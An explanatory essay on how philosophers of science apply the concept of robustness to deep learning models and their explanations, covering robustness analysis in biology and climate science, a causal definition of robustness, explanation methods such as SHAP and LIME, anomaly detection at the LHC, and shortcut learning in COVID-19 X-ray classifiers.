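# The robustness of deep learning models and of their explanations: philosophical accounts

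## Deep learning models, their explanations, and robustness in the philosophy of science

In the philosophy of science, a result is robust if it remains stable when the method, model or assumptions behind it change. For example, a temperature reading is robust if a mercury thermometer and an infrared sensor both give it, and a theorem is robust if it follows from several models with different simplifications. Scientists have long treated robustness as a reason to trust a result. In the 2020s, philosophers began to ask whether similar stability can justify trust in deep learning models, the large neural networks behind most current AI. They study both the models' results and researchers' explanations of them, because nobody can read the reasons for an output directly off a network.

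### Training, testing and deployment

A deep learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. The function consists of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants called biases, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a chest X-ray, and the output a single number between 0 and 1 that a hospital reads as the probability of pneumonia.

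The parameters start out random, so the outputs are useless. To train the network, engineers collect examples with known answers, say a hundred thousand X-rays that doctors have labelled as showing pneumonia or not. They run a small batch through the network and compute the loss, a number that grows as the outputs move away from the labels. The training program then uses calculus to compute the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise with a small increase in each parameter, and moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, one round of training replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ). After many thousands of rounds the loss is low, although nobody has written down a rule for recognising pneumonia.

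Low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a network will work on other patients, since a network with enough parameters can fit those examples without learning anything that carries over. Engineers therefore keep some of the labelled data out of training. Accuracy on this held-out data estimates how well the model generalises to cases it was not trained on. The estimate applies to new cases from the same source as the held-out data, but in deployment, when the model is used outside the laboratory, cases often come from a different source. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote 2023) describes a model that matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, during development. A field study in Thailand then found that the model could not grade many of the photographs from clinics because staff had taken them in poor light.

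### Opacity

A doctor can't find out why the model returned 0.93 for a particular patient by inspecting its internals. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) trace this opacity to two sources. The first is size. Boge elsewhere describes neural networks as nestings of linear and nonlinear functions with sometimes hundreds of billions of free parameters, far more than a person could hold in mind while retracing a calculation. The second is what they call instrumentality, a point from Boge's earlier work. Unlike the symbols for friction and frequency in a physicist's equation for a damped spring, a weight in a network doesn't stand for anything in particular, and it has its value because that value reduced the loss.

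A network small enough to write out shows that these are separate problems. Suppose there are two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and the output y should be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This function does the job:

y = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) − 2·max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0)

So does this one:

y = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + max(x₂ − x₁, 0)

Size is no obstacle here, since anyone can check the four possible cases by hand. But the −2 in the upper formula doesn't describe anything about the task, and it has no counterpart in the lower formula. The formulas are about something only when somebody decides what the variables represent, for instance that the inputs are the two switches on a staircase and the output is the lamp.

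None of this makes the inside of a network uninterpretable in principle. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study what the parts of a trained network do and assign functions to particular components. But these interpretations are added after training and can be mistaken like any other.

### Ways of explaining a model

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that builds methods for making opaque models intelligible. Four kinds of method come up often in the philosophical debate.

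A saliency map is an explanation of a model's output for an image. In the simplest version, a program computes how much a slight change in each pixel would change the output, and colours the image accordingly. If the map of a pneumonia case is bright over the lower left lung, the pixels there strongly influenced the model's score.

The other methods are easier to follow with a table of facts than with an image. For example, a bank might use a model to estimate the risk that an applicant will fail to repay a loan. The bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 0.50, and one applicant, with a low income and high debts, gets 0.80.

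LIME (short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") uses a simple linear formula to approximate how the model scores applicants similar to the one in question. It generates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, records the model's score for each, and fits the formula to those scores, giving most weight to the copies that resemble the applicant most. The formula might be that each extra 1,000 euros of debt adds 0.03 to the risk and each extra 1,000 euros of income subtracts 0.02. It is meant to hold only for similar applicants, so LIME could produce quite different numbers for someone much richer.

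SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. Suppose the average score is 0.40, and the expected score is 0.60 with only the income filled in, 0.50 with only the debts, and 0.80 with both. Income then contributes 0.20 if it is filled in before the debts and 0.30 if it is filled in after them. SHAP averages each feature's contributions over all orders, which gives 0.25 for income and 0.15 for the debts. These add up to 0.40, the difference between the applicant's score and the average.

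A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. For example, if the applicant had owed 11,000 euros less, the risk would have come out at 0.47 and the bank would have lent the money. Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP are instead forms of feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

Such explanations may be wrong about the model. LIME works only from the network's outputs, not its internal computations, and Schuster and Boge warn that the resulting explanation may reflect correlations in the data, or quirks of the explanation method, instead of what the model computes. Philosophers and computer scientists call an explanation faithful when it reflects what the model computes. The only perfectly faithful explanation of a network is a full description of it, which is as hard to understand as the network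 itself, so complete faithfulness is not the goal. Schuster and Boge adopt a formulation in which a good explanation minimises a weighted sum of its discrepancy from the model and its size. The weights depend on the user. An engineer looking for a fault will accept a long explanation for the sake of accuracy, whereas someone deciding whether to rely on a single prediction will usually prefer a short one.

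Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation concerns a single output, such as this applicant's 0.80. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. For example, averaging the size of each feature's SHAP values over all applicants shows which features matter most in general. LIME and counterfactuals are local in their basic form, while SHAP can be used for both.

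Explaining a model also differs from explaining the world. Freiesleben and Grote mention a pneumonia model that owed part of its accuracy to hooks visible at the edges of the X-ray images. A saliency map that highlighted a hook would correctly explain that model, but a doctor would learn nothing about pneumonia from it. Most XAI methods are meant to explain the model, whereas scientists often care more about the patterns it has picked up in the data, which they hope also exist in nature. Schuster and Boge allow both aims but are careful about moving from the first to the second. They note that the input alterations SHAP relies on do not in general establish causes, though they sometimes point to candidate causes that an experiment can then confirm.

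### Robustness before machine learning

The older discussion of robustness begins with Levins's (1966) *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, which considers what a complete model of interacting and evolving species would require. Levins guessed that it would need a hundred simultaneous differential equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Nobody could solve the equations, and a solution would mean nothing to a human reader. Biologists therefore have to simplify, and every simplification raises the doubt whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplification. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they lead to similar results, then "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", as he put it, and the result is a "robust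 theorem", largely free of the details of any one model.

Levins's example is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning that they come to tolerate a wide range of conditions. One of his models has two distinct environments, and another has a continuous range. He uses both to work out which population would be best adapted, but both leave out genetics, so their agreement might be due to that omission. He therefore added a model with an explicit genetic mechanism, one gene with two variants, and the claim held there too.

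He also gave an example of failure, which is at least as instructive. The standard logistic equation for a population of size x is

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K,

where r is the intrinsic rate of increase and K is the number the environment can support. Biologists can derive from it that a high r leads to a smaller average population, and the same result follows from a different system of equations for predators and prey. Two models agree, in other words. But Levins traced both results to one feature that nobody had intended: in these models a high r also speeds up the crash of a population that has overshot. Add a term −px for deaths from outside predators and the result can reverse. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), as long as r is larger than p, and that number goes up with r. Levins called the theorem fragile and declined to assert it as a biological fact.

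Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea from models to science at large. He examines the use of "multiple means of determination", such as different senses, instruments, experimental procedures or derivations, to establish that something is real. He describes robustness analysis as looking for what stays the same across a variety of independent processes, determining how widely and under what conditions it does so, and explaining the cases where it does not. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen credit him with identifying the questions that still occupy philosophers in this area: what robustness analysis is, what value it has as evidence, and under which conditions it has that value.

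Wimsatt supported the idea with a simple probability argument. If each step in a chain of reasoning fails with probability p₀, and the failures are independent, a chain of m steps succeeds with probability (1 − p₀)^m. With p₀ at 0.1 and ten steps, that is about 35 per cent. By contrast, a conclusion reached by m independent routes loses its support only if all of them fail, which happens with probability p₀^m. With three routes and the same p₀, that is one in a thousand. These calculations hold only if the failures are independent. When scientists wrongly assume independence, Wimsatt wrote, the result is illusory robustness. Levins's fragile theorem is an example, because two derivations that looked separate rested on the same unintended feature.

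Philosophers have disputed whether agreement among models, without new observations, can confirm anything at all. Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, answered such criticism with a more exact account of the procedure. In Freiesleben and Grote's summary it has four steps:

1. Collect a sufficiently diverse group of models that all predict a common result.
2. Look for a structure that all of them share and that could be responsible for the result.
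3. Interpret that mathematical structure as a description of causes in the world.
4. State a robust theorem: other things being equal, if the common structure is present, the result will occur.

Climate science is the standard example. No general theory lets researchers calculate the effect of every factor on the climate, so research groups build large simulations from fluid dynamics, thermodynamics and the physics of radiation, and they represent clouds and other small-scale processes in different ways. *Confirmation and Robustness of Climate Models* (Lloyd, 2010) describes simulations of the twentieth century's average temperature. The simulated curve follows the observed one closely when the simulations include greenhouse gases, aerosol pollution and natural causes, but not when they include natural causes alone. Many groups have reproduced this close fit with different models that share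 the same basic account of the causes. The common structure is the warming effect of greenhouse gases, and the robust theorem is that, other things being equal, a rise in their concentration raises the global temperature.

Lloyd requires more than agreement, since a sceptic can reply that modellers tune their simulations to the temperature record, which makes a good fit unsurprising. She points out that simulations with greenhouse gases also matched the observed changes in the height of the tropopause, the boundary between the lower and the upper atmosphere, although modellers had not used that information to build them. She also wants the parts of the models to have independent support, as when satellites and ground stations confirmed the values for water vapour. In *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (2015) she builds this requirement into her definition of model robustness, which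 requires that the models vary in their construction, have independent support for it, and share a causal factor.

### From climate models to networks

Freiesleben and Grote argue that philosophers cannot apply this procedure unchanged to deep learning. They give three reasons, each against applying a particular part of it.

In machine learning, prediction takes priority over representation, and whether a model mirrors the structure of what it predicts matters only so far as that improves the predictions. A climate modeller includes greenhouse gases because they are in the atmosphere and absorb heat, whereas an engineer keeps whatever parameters give accurate outputs. There is then little basis for Weisberg's third step, reading the mathematics as a description of causes. The pneumonia model with its hooks shows why this matters, since networks trained on the same images might agree because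 they all depend on the hooks.

Opacity also hinders an earlier step, the search for a shared structure. Anyone who knows the equations of twenty climate simulations can find the term for carbon dioxide in each, but nobody can find a shared structure in twenty networks by comparing their weights. Even the two staircase formulas above, which contain only a handful of numbers each, give identical outputs and have no obvious part in common.

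Levins and Weisberg hold the problem constant and change the model, whereas machine learning engineers usually take one trained model and test it on many sets of data, such as images from other hospitals or photographs in worse light. When engineers have a diverse group of models, they tend to combine them into a single predictor, called an ensemble, because it is more accurate and more stable than its members, and they seldom study what the members have in common.

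Some of these reasons would be easier to remove than others. The last describes a habit, and researchers could train fifty networks and compare them. Opacity is a matter of degree, and better methods of interpretation would reduce it. The priority of prediction is harder to remove because it follows from what training does. It is also not unique to neural networks. Freiesleben and Grote concede that complex computer simulations, with their many adjustable parameters, are partly in the same position, and that climate scientists judge theirs partly by performance, for example by checking them against past climate events. They still decline to adopt the existing accounts of robust simulations, because those accounts are tailored to particular sciences such as particle physics and because some problems arise only in machine learning, such as tiny adversarial changes to an input that turn a correct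 output into an error. Their own proposal starts from the idea that something stays stable while something else changes.

Explanations of networks fit the older pattern more closely. A researcher can apply a saliency map, LIME and SHAP to the same output, and these methods differ enough that they should not all fail in the same way. Schuster and Boge apply Levins's dictum to such explanations, and they state that they are not concerned with the robustness of the models' results. Philosophers therefore face two questions about a deep learning model. The first is whether its results stay stable when the data, the training or the conditions of use change. The second is whether explanations of it stay stable across similar cases and agree when they come from different methods.

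## Robustness as stability under intervention

Machine learning researchers use the word "robust" for many things. An engineer working on self-driving cars may mean that nobody can blind the car's vision system with a coloured patch, while an epidemiologist may mean that forecasts of a virus's spread stay accurate after people have read them and changed their behaviour. Freiesleben and Grote propose one definition for all these uses. They reject the view that "robustness" is a loose label for unrelated problems, and also the view that it is a new name for something statisticians already study, such as generalisation.

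### The definition

Freiesleben and Grote think that calling a single thing robust, as people do with a coffee machine that keeps working, is too vague to test because it doesn't specify the conditions. They think a proper claim has to name four things. The target is what should stay stable, such as a model's accuracy. The modifier is what changes, such as the machine that takes the X-rays. The domain is the range of changes that the claim covers, because hardly anything stays stable under every change. The tolerance is how much the target may change, because it rarely has to stay exactly the same. A target is robust to a modifier if no change to the modifier within the domain changes the target by more than the tolerance.

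In symbols, let T be the target, M the modifier, D the domain and α the tolerance, and let d be a function that measures the distance between two states of the target. Then T is robust to M if and only if

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D.

The do-operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. Writing do(M = m) means that somebody sets M to the value m, rather than merely finding M at that value. In an invented example, a hospital tests a pneumonia classifier on images from its main scanner, A, and measures an accuracy of 0.92. On images from a portable scanner, which nurses wheel to patients who are too ill to walk, the accuracy is only 0.70. The scanner may not explain the whole gap, because very ill patients are harder to diagnose on any machine. To measure the scanner's own effect, the hospital would have to take portable images of the patients who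 normally go to scanner A. Suppose the accuracy on those images would be 0.79. That is the accuracy under do(M = portable), while 0.70 is the accuracy under ordinary conditioning on M = portable. The scanner therefore accounts for 13 of the 22 percentage points between 0.92 and 0.70, and the choice of patients accounts for the other 9.

A robustness claim is true if the target would stay within the tolerance under the intervention, whether or not anyone carries it out.

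Suppose the hospital works out the accuracy under intervention for four scanners:

| Scanner | Accuracy under do(M = m) | Distance from 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Portable | 0.79 | 0.13 |

With a domain of A, B and C and a tolerance of 0.05, the classifier's accuracy is robust to the type of scanner, since the largest distance is 0.04. The same accuracy is not robust if the hospital adds the portable scanner to the domain, or if it keeps the original domain but lowers the tolerance to 0.03. The classifier is identical in all three cases, so "this classifier is robust" has no truth value until somebody specifies the property, what it is robust to, the domain and the tolerance.

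The accuracy is trivially robust to the colour of the scanner's casing, because the colour isn't a cause of it. Freiesleben and Grote are interested in modifiers that can affect the target but, within some range, don't affect it much.

### The pipeline

To find the possible targets and modifiers, they go through the steps of building a model, which they call the pipeline. Developers first conceptualise the task by deciding what to predict, from which information, how to measure it and which loss to use. They then collect data and may augment it, for example by adding mirrored copies of images. They split the data held out of training into validation data, for choosing hyperparameters (settings that aren't learned in training, such as the step size), and test data, for estimating the finished model's error. They train many candidates and usually pick the one with the lowest test error. Finally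 they deploy it, often with nobody checking the incoming data.

Anything in the pipeline can be a target or a modifier, but the modifier has to come before the target. For example, the step size can affect the deployed model's accuracy but not the reverse, because the developers chose the step size months earlier. A target that came before its modifier would be robust only trivially, as accuracy is to paint, because the modifier couldn't affect it.

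Applying the rule to deployed models takes some care, because a model's predictions can change the data it later receives. Freiesleben and Grote allow for such loops. The order still holds if we date each step, so that this month's predictions come before next month's patient data.

Task conceptualisation comes first, so the choices made there could affect every target. They are also the hardest to study, and Freiesleben and Grote leave them out for lack of research. The omission matters because if a hospital trains a classifier to predict what doctors wrote in the file instead of who was ill, no test with new scanners will reveal the mistake.

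### What can change, and what should stay stable

Most research takes performance in deployment as the target, and Freiesleben and Grote classify this research by how the data change. Their running example is a model that detects COVID-19 from X-ray images.

A model can fail even when the deployment data come from the same source as the training data. If most of the infected patients in a small training set happen to be women, the model may treat anatomical signs of sex as signs of infection, a shortcut that works in the sample but not in the wider population. The modifier here is the sampling. More data, or more representative data, usually helps.

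A natural distribution shift occurs when conditions change without anybody intending to mislead the model. For example, a hospital buys a new camera, the lighting is different, or the patients are older. Sometimes the disease changes. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model trained in 2020 to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms such as a dry cough and a lost sense of smell. By the end of 2022 the virus had mutated, and these symptoms were less common among the infected.

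They classify this case as a label shift, a change in how often each answer is correct. In the usual technical sense, though, a label shift changes only the proportion of people who are infected, not their symptoms. That alone can mislead a model. Suppose 60 per cent of infected people cough and 10 per cent of the others do. If 20 per cent of patients are infected, a patient who coughs has a 60 per cent chance of being infected. If only 2 per cent are infected, the chance is about 11 per cent, and a model that still reports 60 per cent is badly wrong.

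In an adversarial shift, someone alters the inputs to cause errors. An attacker might take a photograph of a harmless mole and add noise too faint for a doctor to see, so that the model classifies the mole as malignant with high confidence. Attackers don't need access to the network's parameters, since an alteration that fools one model often fools others. Developers have proposed many defences, but most work only against certain attacks, and some reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

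A model can also shift the distribution through its own predictions, an effect called performative prediction. If a hospital uses the COVID-19 model to decide whom to treat first, people who distrust algorithms may go elsewhere, and the model is then used on different patients from those it was trained for. Strategic classification is a special case in which people change their behaviour to get a better result, for example by making small financial transactions to raise a credit score. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on the new data. But the retrained model changes people's behaviour too, and the process stabilises only under very demanding conditions.

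The target can also be a single prediction, in which case the main modifier is the values of the input features. Sometimes a prediction ought to depend on these values. Freiesleben and Grote mention a model that predicts acute kidney failure up to 48 hours in advance. Its developers manipulated the weight of diagnostic markers to see whether the output changed, as it should if the model tracks something medically significant. Other features should have no effect. If a bank's model approves an applicant but would have refused one of a different gender with the same finances, many people would call that refusal unfair, and the prediction should then be robust to gender.

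Explanations can also be the target of robustness. They can change with the input, the model or the settings of the explanation method, and a later section describes the experiments. This instability matters most when people act on an explanation. Suppose the loan applicant from the previous section pays off 11,000 euros of debt because, according to a counterfactual explanation, this would be enough to get the loan. If the bank has retrained its model in the meantime, the new model may still reject the application. If many applicants follow the advice, they can also make it invalid by changing the data on which the bank trains its next model.

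### Testing and improving

Freiesleben and Grote distinguish testing a model's robustness from improving it. In a test, the model stays fixed and the data vary. For example, an auditor runs the COVID-19 model on images from several X-ray devices and checks whether its accuracy drops. If it doesn't, the hospital has more reason to use the model.

If it doesn't, the developers need a different model. They now keep the deployment conditions fixed, for example by using only images from the portable scanner, and vary how they build the model. They may know from earlier experiments that models perform better on images from unfamiliar devices after training on images with altered backgrounds. They apply that technique and compare the result with what the default method would have given.

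Testing a model and improving it can be described in the same vocabulary, but the definition of robustness fits only testing. An auditor who changes the scanner hopes that accuracy will barely change, while a developer who changes the training data hopes that it will improve a lot. Both need to know what would happen under an intervention, which is one reason Freiesleben and Grote want a causal definition. From a bad score on portable images alone, developers can't tell whether to address differences in the scanners or in the patients.

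### Generalisation, extrapolation and uncertainty

Freiesleben and Grote distinguish robustness from the closest older concept, generalisation in the narrow sense of low error on new data from the same source as the training data. They say that robustness concerns what happens when the environment changes, while this kind of generalisation concerns a static environment. They add that generalisation is necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

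Their formula doesn't imply that a model must generalise well to be robust. A classifier that guesses at random gets half of the answers right on every scanner, so its accuracy doesn't change and it satisfies the definition perfectly. They are aware that robustness is relative to an initial state, and elsewhere they say more carefully that an analysis of robustness is only meaningful once a model generalises well enough. That is a sensible rule for auditors, but it isn't part of the definition.

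Some researchers use "generalisation" more broadly, to include performance on data from other sources, which brings it much closer to robustness. Freiesleben and Grote still prefer to speak of robustness, for three reasons. First, people who use "generalisation" in the broad sense rarely say which other sources they mean or how large a drop in performance they would accept. Second, they apply the word only to performance, not to explanations. Third, the term has no causal content. The first reason is the weakest, since anyone could add a domain and a tolerance to the broader notion. A better reason for a separate concept is that robustness also applies to targets other than performance.

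Extrapolation means predicting outside the range of the training data. If a model has seen values of x up to 6, a prediction for x = 3 is interpolation and a prediction for x = 10 is extrapolation, although with thousands of pixels it is hard to say where the range ends. Freiesleben and Grote argue that extrapolation assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers, P(Y | X), stays the same and only the inputs become unfamiliar. Robustness can also concern changes in that relation, so extrapolation is at most one kind of robustness. In the cough example, the inputs are entirely familiar, but the chance of infection given a cough falls from 60 to 11 per cent.

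Uncertainty quantification, the practice of estimating how far a result might be off, weights each scenario by its probability, while robustness treats every scenario in the domain alike. Suppose a clinic expects 60 per cent of its images to come from scanner A, 20 per cent from B, 17 per cent from C and 3 per cent from the portable one. With the accuracies in the table, the expected accuracy is about 0.905, only 1.5 points below 0.92. Yet with a tolerance of 0.05, the accuracy isn't robust over the four scanners, because it drops by more than 0.05 on the portable one, no matter how rarely the clinic uses that scanner. Uncertainty quantification can thus give a reassuring average even if the worst case is very bad. But a doctor treating one patient learns more from the model's uncertainty about that patient than from a guarantee about its overall performance.

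The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because people consider probability when they choose the domain. A clinic that excludes the portable scanner from the domain because it rarely uses one has given that scanner a weight of zero.

In *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers mostly measure robustness as if it were ordinary generalisation, using scores based on accuracy, and that this has no theoretical justification. They propose Posterior Agreement, which measures how well a model's probabilities for the possible answers agree when the data change, and which needs no labels. They tested it on adversarial attacks and on models given data from unfamiliar sources, varying the kind of shift, its size and the share of the data affected. They report that it distinguished between models better than accuracy did.

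A classifier's accuracy can stay the same while its individual predictions change. In an invented case, a classifier labels 1,000 patients as ill or healthy, first from images taken with scanner A and then from images of the same patients taken with scanner B. It makes 100 errors each time, but on different patients. The accuracy is 0.90 in both rounds, although 200 patients receive a different diagnosis in the second. Freiesleben and Grote's definition already covers this case, because it allows accuracy to be robust to the scanner when the individual predictions are not. Their distinction between robustness and generalisation therefore still holds. Freiesleben and Grote make accuracy in deployment their main target, but Carvalho and colleagues give a reason to take the distinction further.

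Carvalho and colleagues developed their agreement measure for covariate shifts, in which the inputs change but the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. Freiesleben and Grote classify this as extrapolation. When the relation changes too, as with the cough, a model can be wrong precisely because its outputs have stayed the same, and a measure that doesn't use labels can't detect the error. Agreement alone also wouldn't rule out a model that gives every patient the same probability. To find out whether a classifier still works, a hospital will need some labelled images from the new conditions.

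### Does the relation have to be causal?

Freiesleben and Grote follow the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, on which one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. They consider the objection that a trained network is a mathematical function, and that a function's input doesn't cause its output, any more than 3 causes 9 when it is squared. They reply that any network researchers test is running on a physical machine, so the test is an experiment on a physical system. They add that a purely functional relation can still be described causally, even if this means "taking a sledgehammer to crack a nut".

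Schuster and Boge object that scientists also analyse the robustness of models in the abstract, where a result follows from assumptions by deduction, and that it would be strange to say that changing an assumption causes the result to change. For example, the extra term for outside predators overturns Levins's fragile theorem by algebra alone.

They are right about Levins, but the objection is only a limited problem for a definition that Freiesleben and Grote designed for machine learning and recommend only tentatively for other fields. Even within machine learning, how much the causal reading matters depends on the modifier. If a researcher changes some pixels and recalculates the output of a fixed network, do(M = m) only means putting a different input into the function, and dropping the "do" changes none of the numbers. In the scanner example, dropping it does change the result. The accuracy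 for the portable scanner becomes 0.70, and the hospital mistakes an effect of how ill its patients are for an effect of the scanner. So a fully general definition should require only that the target depend on the modifier in some way, whether causally or logically, but hospitals need the causal version.

### When a model ought to react

According to Schuster and Boge, a manuscript on deep learning and discovery by Boge, Krämer and Zeitnitz argues for a broader notion of robustness than the usual insensitivity to changes in the input, because models that look for anomalies in particle physics have to be sensitive to subtle changes. On their account, the insensitivity may concern the input, the architecture, the training or the conditions of testing, and the context determines which of these matter.

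At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, physicists smash protons together and search the debris for particles that the Standard Model, the accepted theory, doesn't predict. They usually look for something a rival theory predicts. Those searches have found little, so physicists have tried to find anomalies without deciding in advance what they should look like. According to *Sensitivity to New Physics Phenomena in Anomaly Detection* (2025), the collider's two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, have adopted such techniques.

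One technique uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Physicists train it on ordinary collisions. Those few numbers can't hold every detail, so the network has to learn regularities that ordinary collisions share, and it should do badly at rebuilding a collision that lacks them. The reconstruction error is the anomaly score.

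Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics*. They used simulated images of jets, the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons leave behind. Their autoencoder compressed each image from 40 by 40 pixels to 32 numbers. They first trained it on 100,000 ordinary jets from light quarks and gluons and treated jets from the much heavier top quark as anomalies. The autoencoder detected the top jets, as in earlier studies. But when they trained the same design on top jets and treated the ordinary jets as anomalies, it did worse than random guessing.

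A top quark decays into three smaller jets, so its images are more complex and have more bright pixels. The autoencoder learned to rebuild the few brightest pixels well and ignored most of the rest, so it could rebuild simple images easily whatever it had trained on. The anomalies in the original task happened to be the complex images, and their high error made the method appear to detect anomalies in general. When the task was reversed, the anomalies were the simple images, which the autoencoder rebuilt well. Its success in the original task therefore gives little reason to expect that the method would find a new particle, since nobody knows whether the particle's traces would look more complex than the background.

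In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the target in this experiment is the rate at which the detector finds anomalies, and the modifier is the choice of which jets count as normal. The target was not robust. In these terms, sensitivity and robustness don't conflict, because the anomaly score should change when the physics does, while the success rate should stay the same. But the definition sets only an upper limit on how far a target may move, so it can't directly require a score to move by at least a certain amount. (Schuster and Boge's criteria for explanations, which a later section sets out, include a lower limit.) The target therefore has to be the success rate, and measuring that requires knowing which events really are anomalies. Physicists know this in a simulation, but not when they are looking for something unknown.

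Boge and de Regt (2025), in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, take up the manuscript's conclusion that robustness trades off against freedom from theory. A method that assumes little about the anomalies works for some kinds and fails for others. Physicists can improve it by building in expectations about what they might find, but then it depends on theory again. As further evidence, Boge and de Regt cite experiments by Fraser and colleagues, who combined different training losses with different anomaly scores and found that the best combination depended on the kind of anomaly.

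It is still unclear how strict the trade-off is. Boge and de Regt call the attempts by Finke and colleagues to repair the autoencoder without theory quite unsuccessful, but Finke and colleagues were more positive. After they changed how the images represent brightness and how the loss compares pixels, the same setup worked in both directions, though they stressed that a powerful detector for anomalies of any kind still didn't exist. *Theory-informed neural networks for particle physics* (2025) offers some support for the trade-off. It reports that an autoencoder scored only about 0.645, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and missed subtle differences that a theory-based method was sensitive to. The autoencoder did much better when the events also differed in an obvious way, in their total mass. However, a better autoencoder might have narrowed the gap, and the theory-based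 method has so far been tested only under idealised conditions that leave out the effects of the detector.

A detector also has to avoid reporting some changes as discoveries. If the calibration of an instrument drifts, every measurement shifts a little, and a sensitive detector may report new physics. *Covariant Contrastive Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Anomaly Detection* (2026) proposes training the network so that its internal representation of the data changes in proportion to such drifts, which lets a statistical test take them into account. The representation is deliberately unstable, in a predictable way, so that the conclusions drawn from it can be stable. Saying only that the network "is robust" would obscure this difference, so a robustness claim needs to name its target.

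Freiesleben and Grote accept that stability can be a fault. They mention saliency maps that hardly changed when researchers changed the model the maps were supposed to explain, and they count this against the maps.

### What the user has to decide

Freiesleben and Grote's definition leaves the choice of domain, tolerance and distance function to whoever makes the robustness claim. They leave the domain open because every model performs badly under some conditions, as the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory imply, so nobody can demand robustness to everything. Users have to ask which changes might occur and which worst case they need a guarantee against. The tolerance depends on what is at stake. It should be much smaller for a model that helps doctors make decisions than for a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

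The choice of distance function can also change whether a classifier counts as robust. If a better scanner raised the accuracy from 0.92 to 0.99, the ordinary distance would be 0.07, and with a tolerance of 0.05 the classifier would fail the test because it had improved. An auditor will therefore want to count only losses in accuracy. The scale matters as well. On scanner C, accuracy falls by only four percentage points, from 0.92 to 0.88, but the number of errors rises by half, from 8 to 12 in every hundred patients.

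These choices let a manufacturer cheat. After seeing the results for all four scanners, it can leave out the portable one, set the tolerance at 0.05 and truthfully announce that the classifier is robust. A hospital can protect itself by fixing the domain, the distance function and the tolerance before anyone runs the test.

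## Why accurate models give fragile results

A medical imaging model can pass all its developers' tests and still fail a hospital's, partly because of how it is trained. Using a pattern that helps predict the diagnosis lowers the training loss, whether the pattern comes from the disease, the camera or the person who filed the images. If the held-out data contain the same pattern, using it also raises the test score.

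### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

In 2020 many research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected a problem with the data. Because the disease was new, the groups had taken images of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly, and a network could give the right diagnosis by recognising an image's source. DeGrave and colleagues call this worst-case confounding.

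They trained networks in the same way on two datasets. The first imitated the data that the other groups had used. Its 112,120 negative images came from one hospital in the United States, and its 408 positive images came from a public collection of figures from scientific publications and pictures from websites. The second dataset should have been safer because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain, with 96,270 negative images from one hospital and 1,596 positive images from several. They tested each network on held-out images from its own dataset and then on images from the other.

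They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen infected patient a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Both networks reached 0.99 on images from their own dataset. On images from the other dataset, one fell to 0.76 and the other to 0.70, so training on the Valencia data was no safer. The first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost about 60 per cent.

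A drop like this could have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues checked some of them. Simpler networks, which might have been less prone to pick up accidental patterns, did no better. The drop also remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. This second check addressed the possibility that the task itself had changed, since images that doctors choose for publication probably show clearer signs of disease than those of everyone with a positive laboratory test.

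They then used explanation methods to find out what the networks relied on. Saliency maps were sometimes bright over the lungs, where a doctor would look, but also often over arrows, the edges of the image, the outline of the heart, and the laterality markers, which are letters marking the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic images, to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as it should have, but it frequently added or removed markers as well.

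A saliency map can misrepresent how a network works, so they tested the markers' effect directly. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image and changed nothing else. In their example, the network's odds that the infected patient had COVID-19 fell from about 22,000 to 1 to about 79 to 1. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The marker swap is the best evidence in the study because it is the kind of intervention that Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness requires.

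The markers are a shortcut, and testing at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in both datasets. If more men than women are infected in both datasets, a network can use sex to predict infection and pass the external test without learning anything about lungs. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

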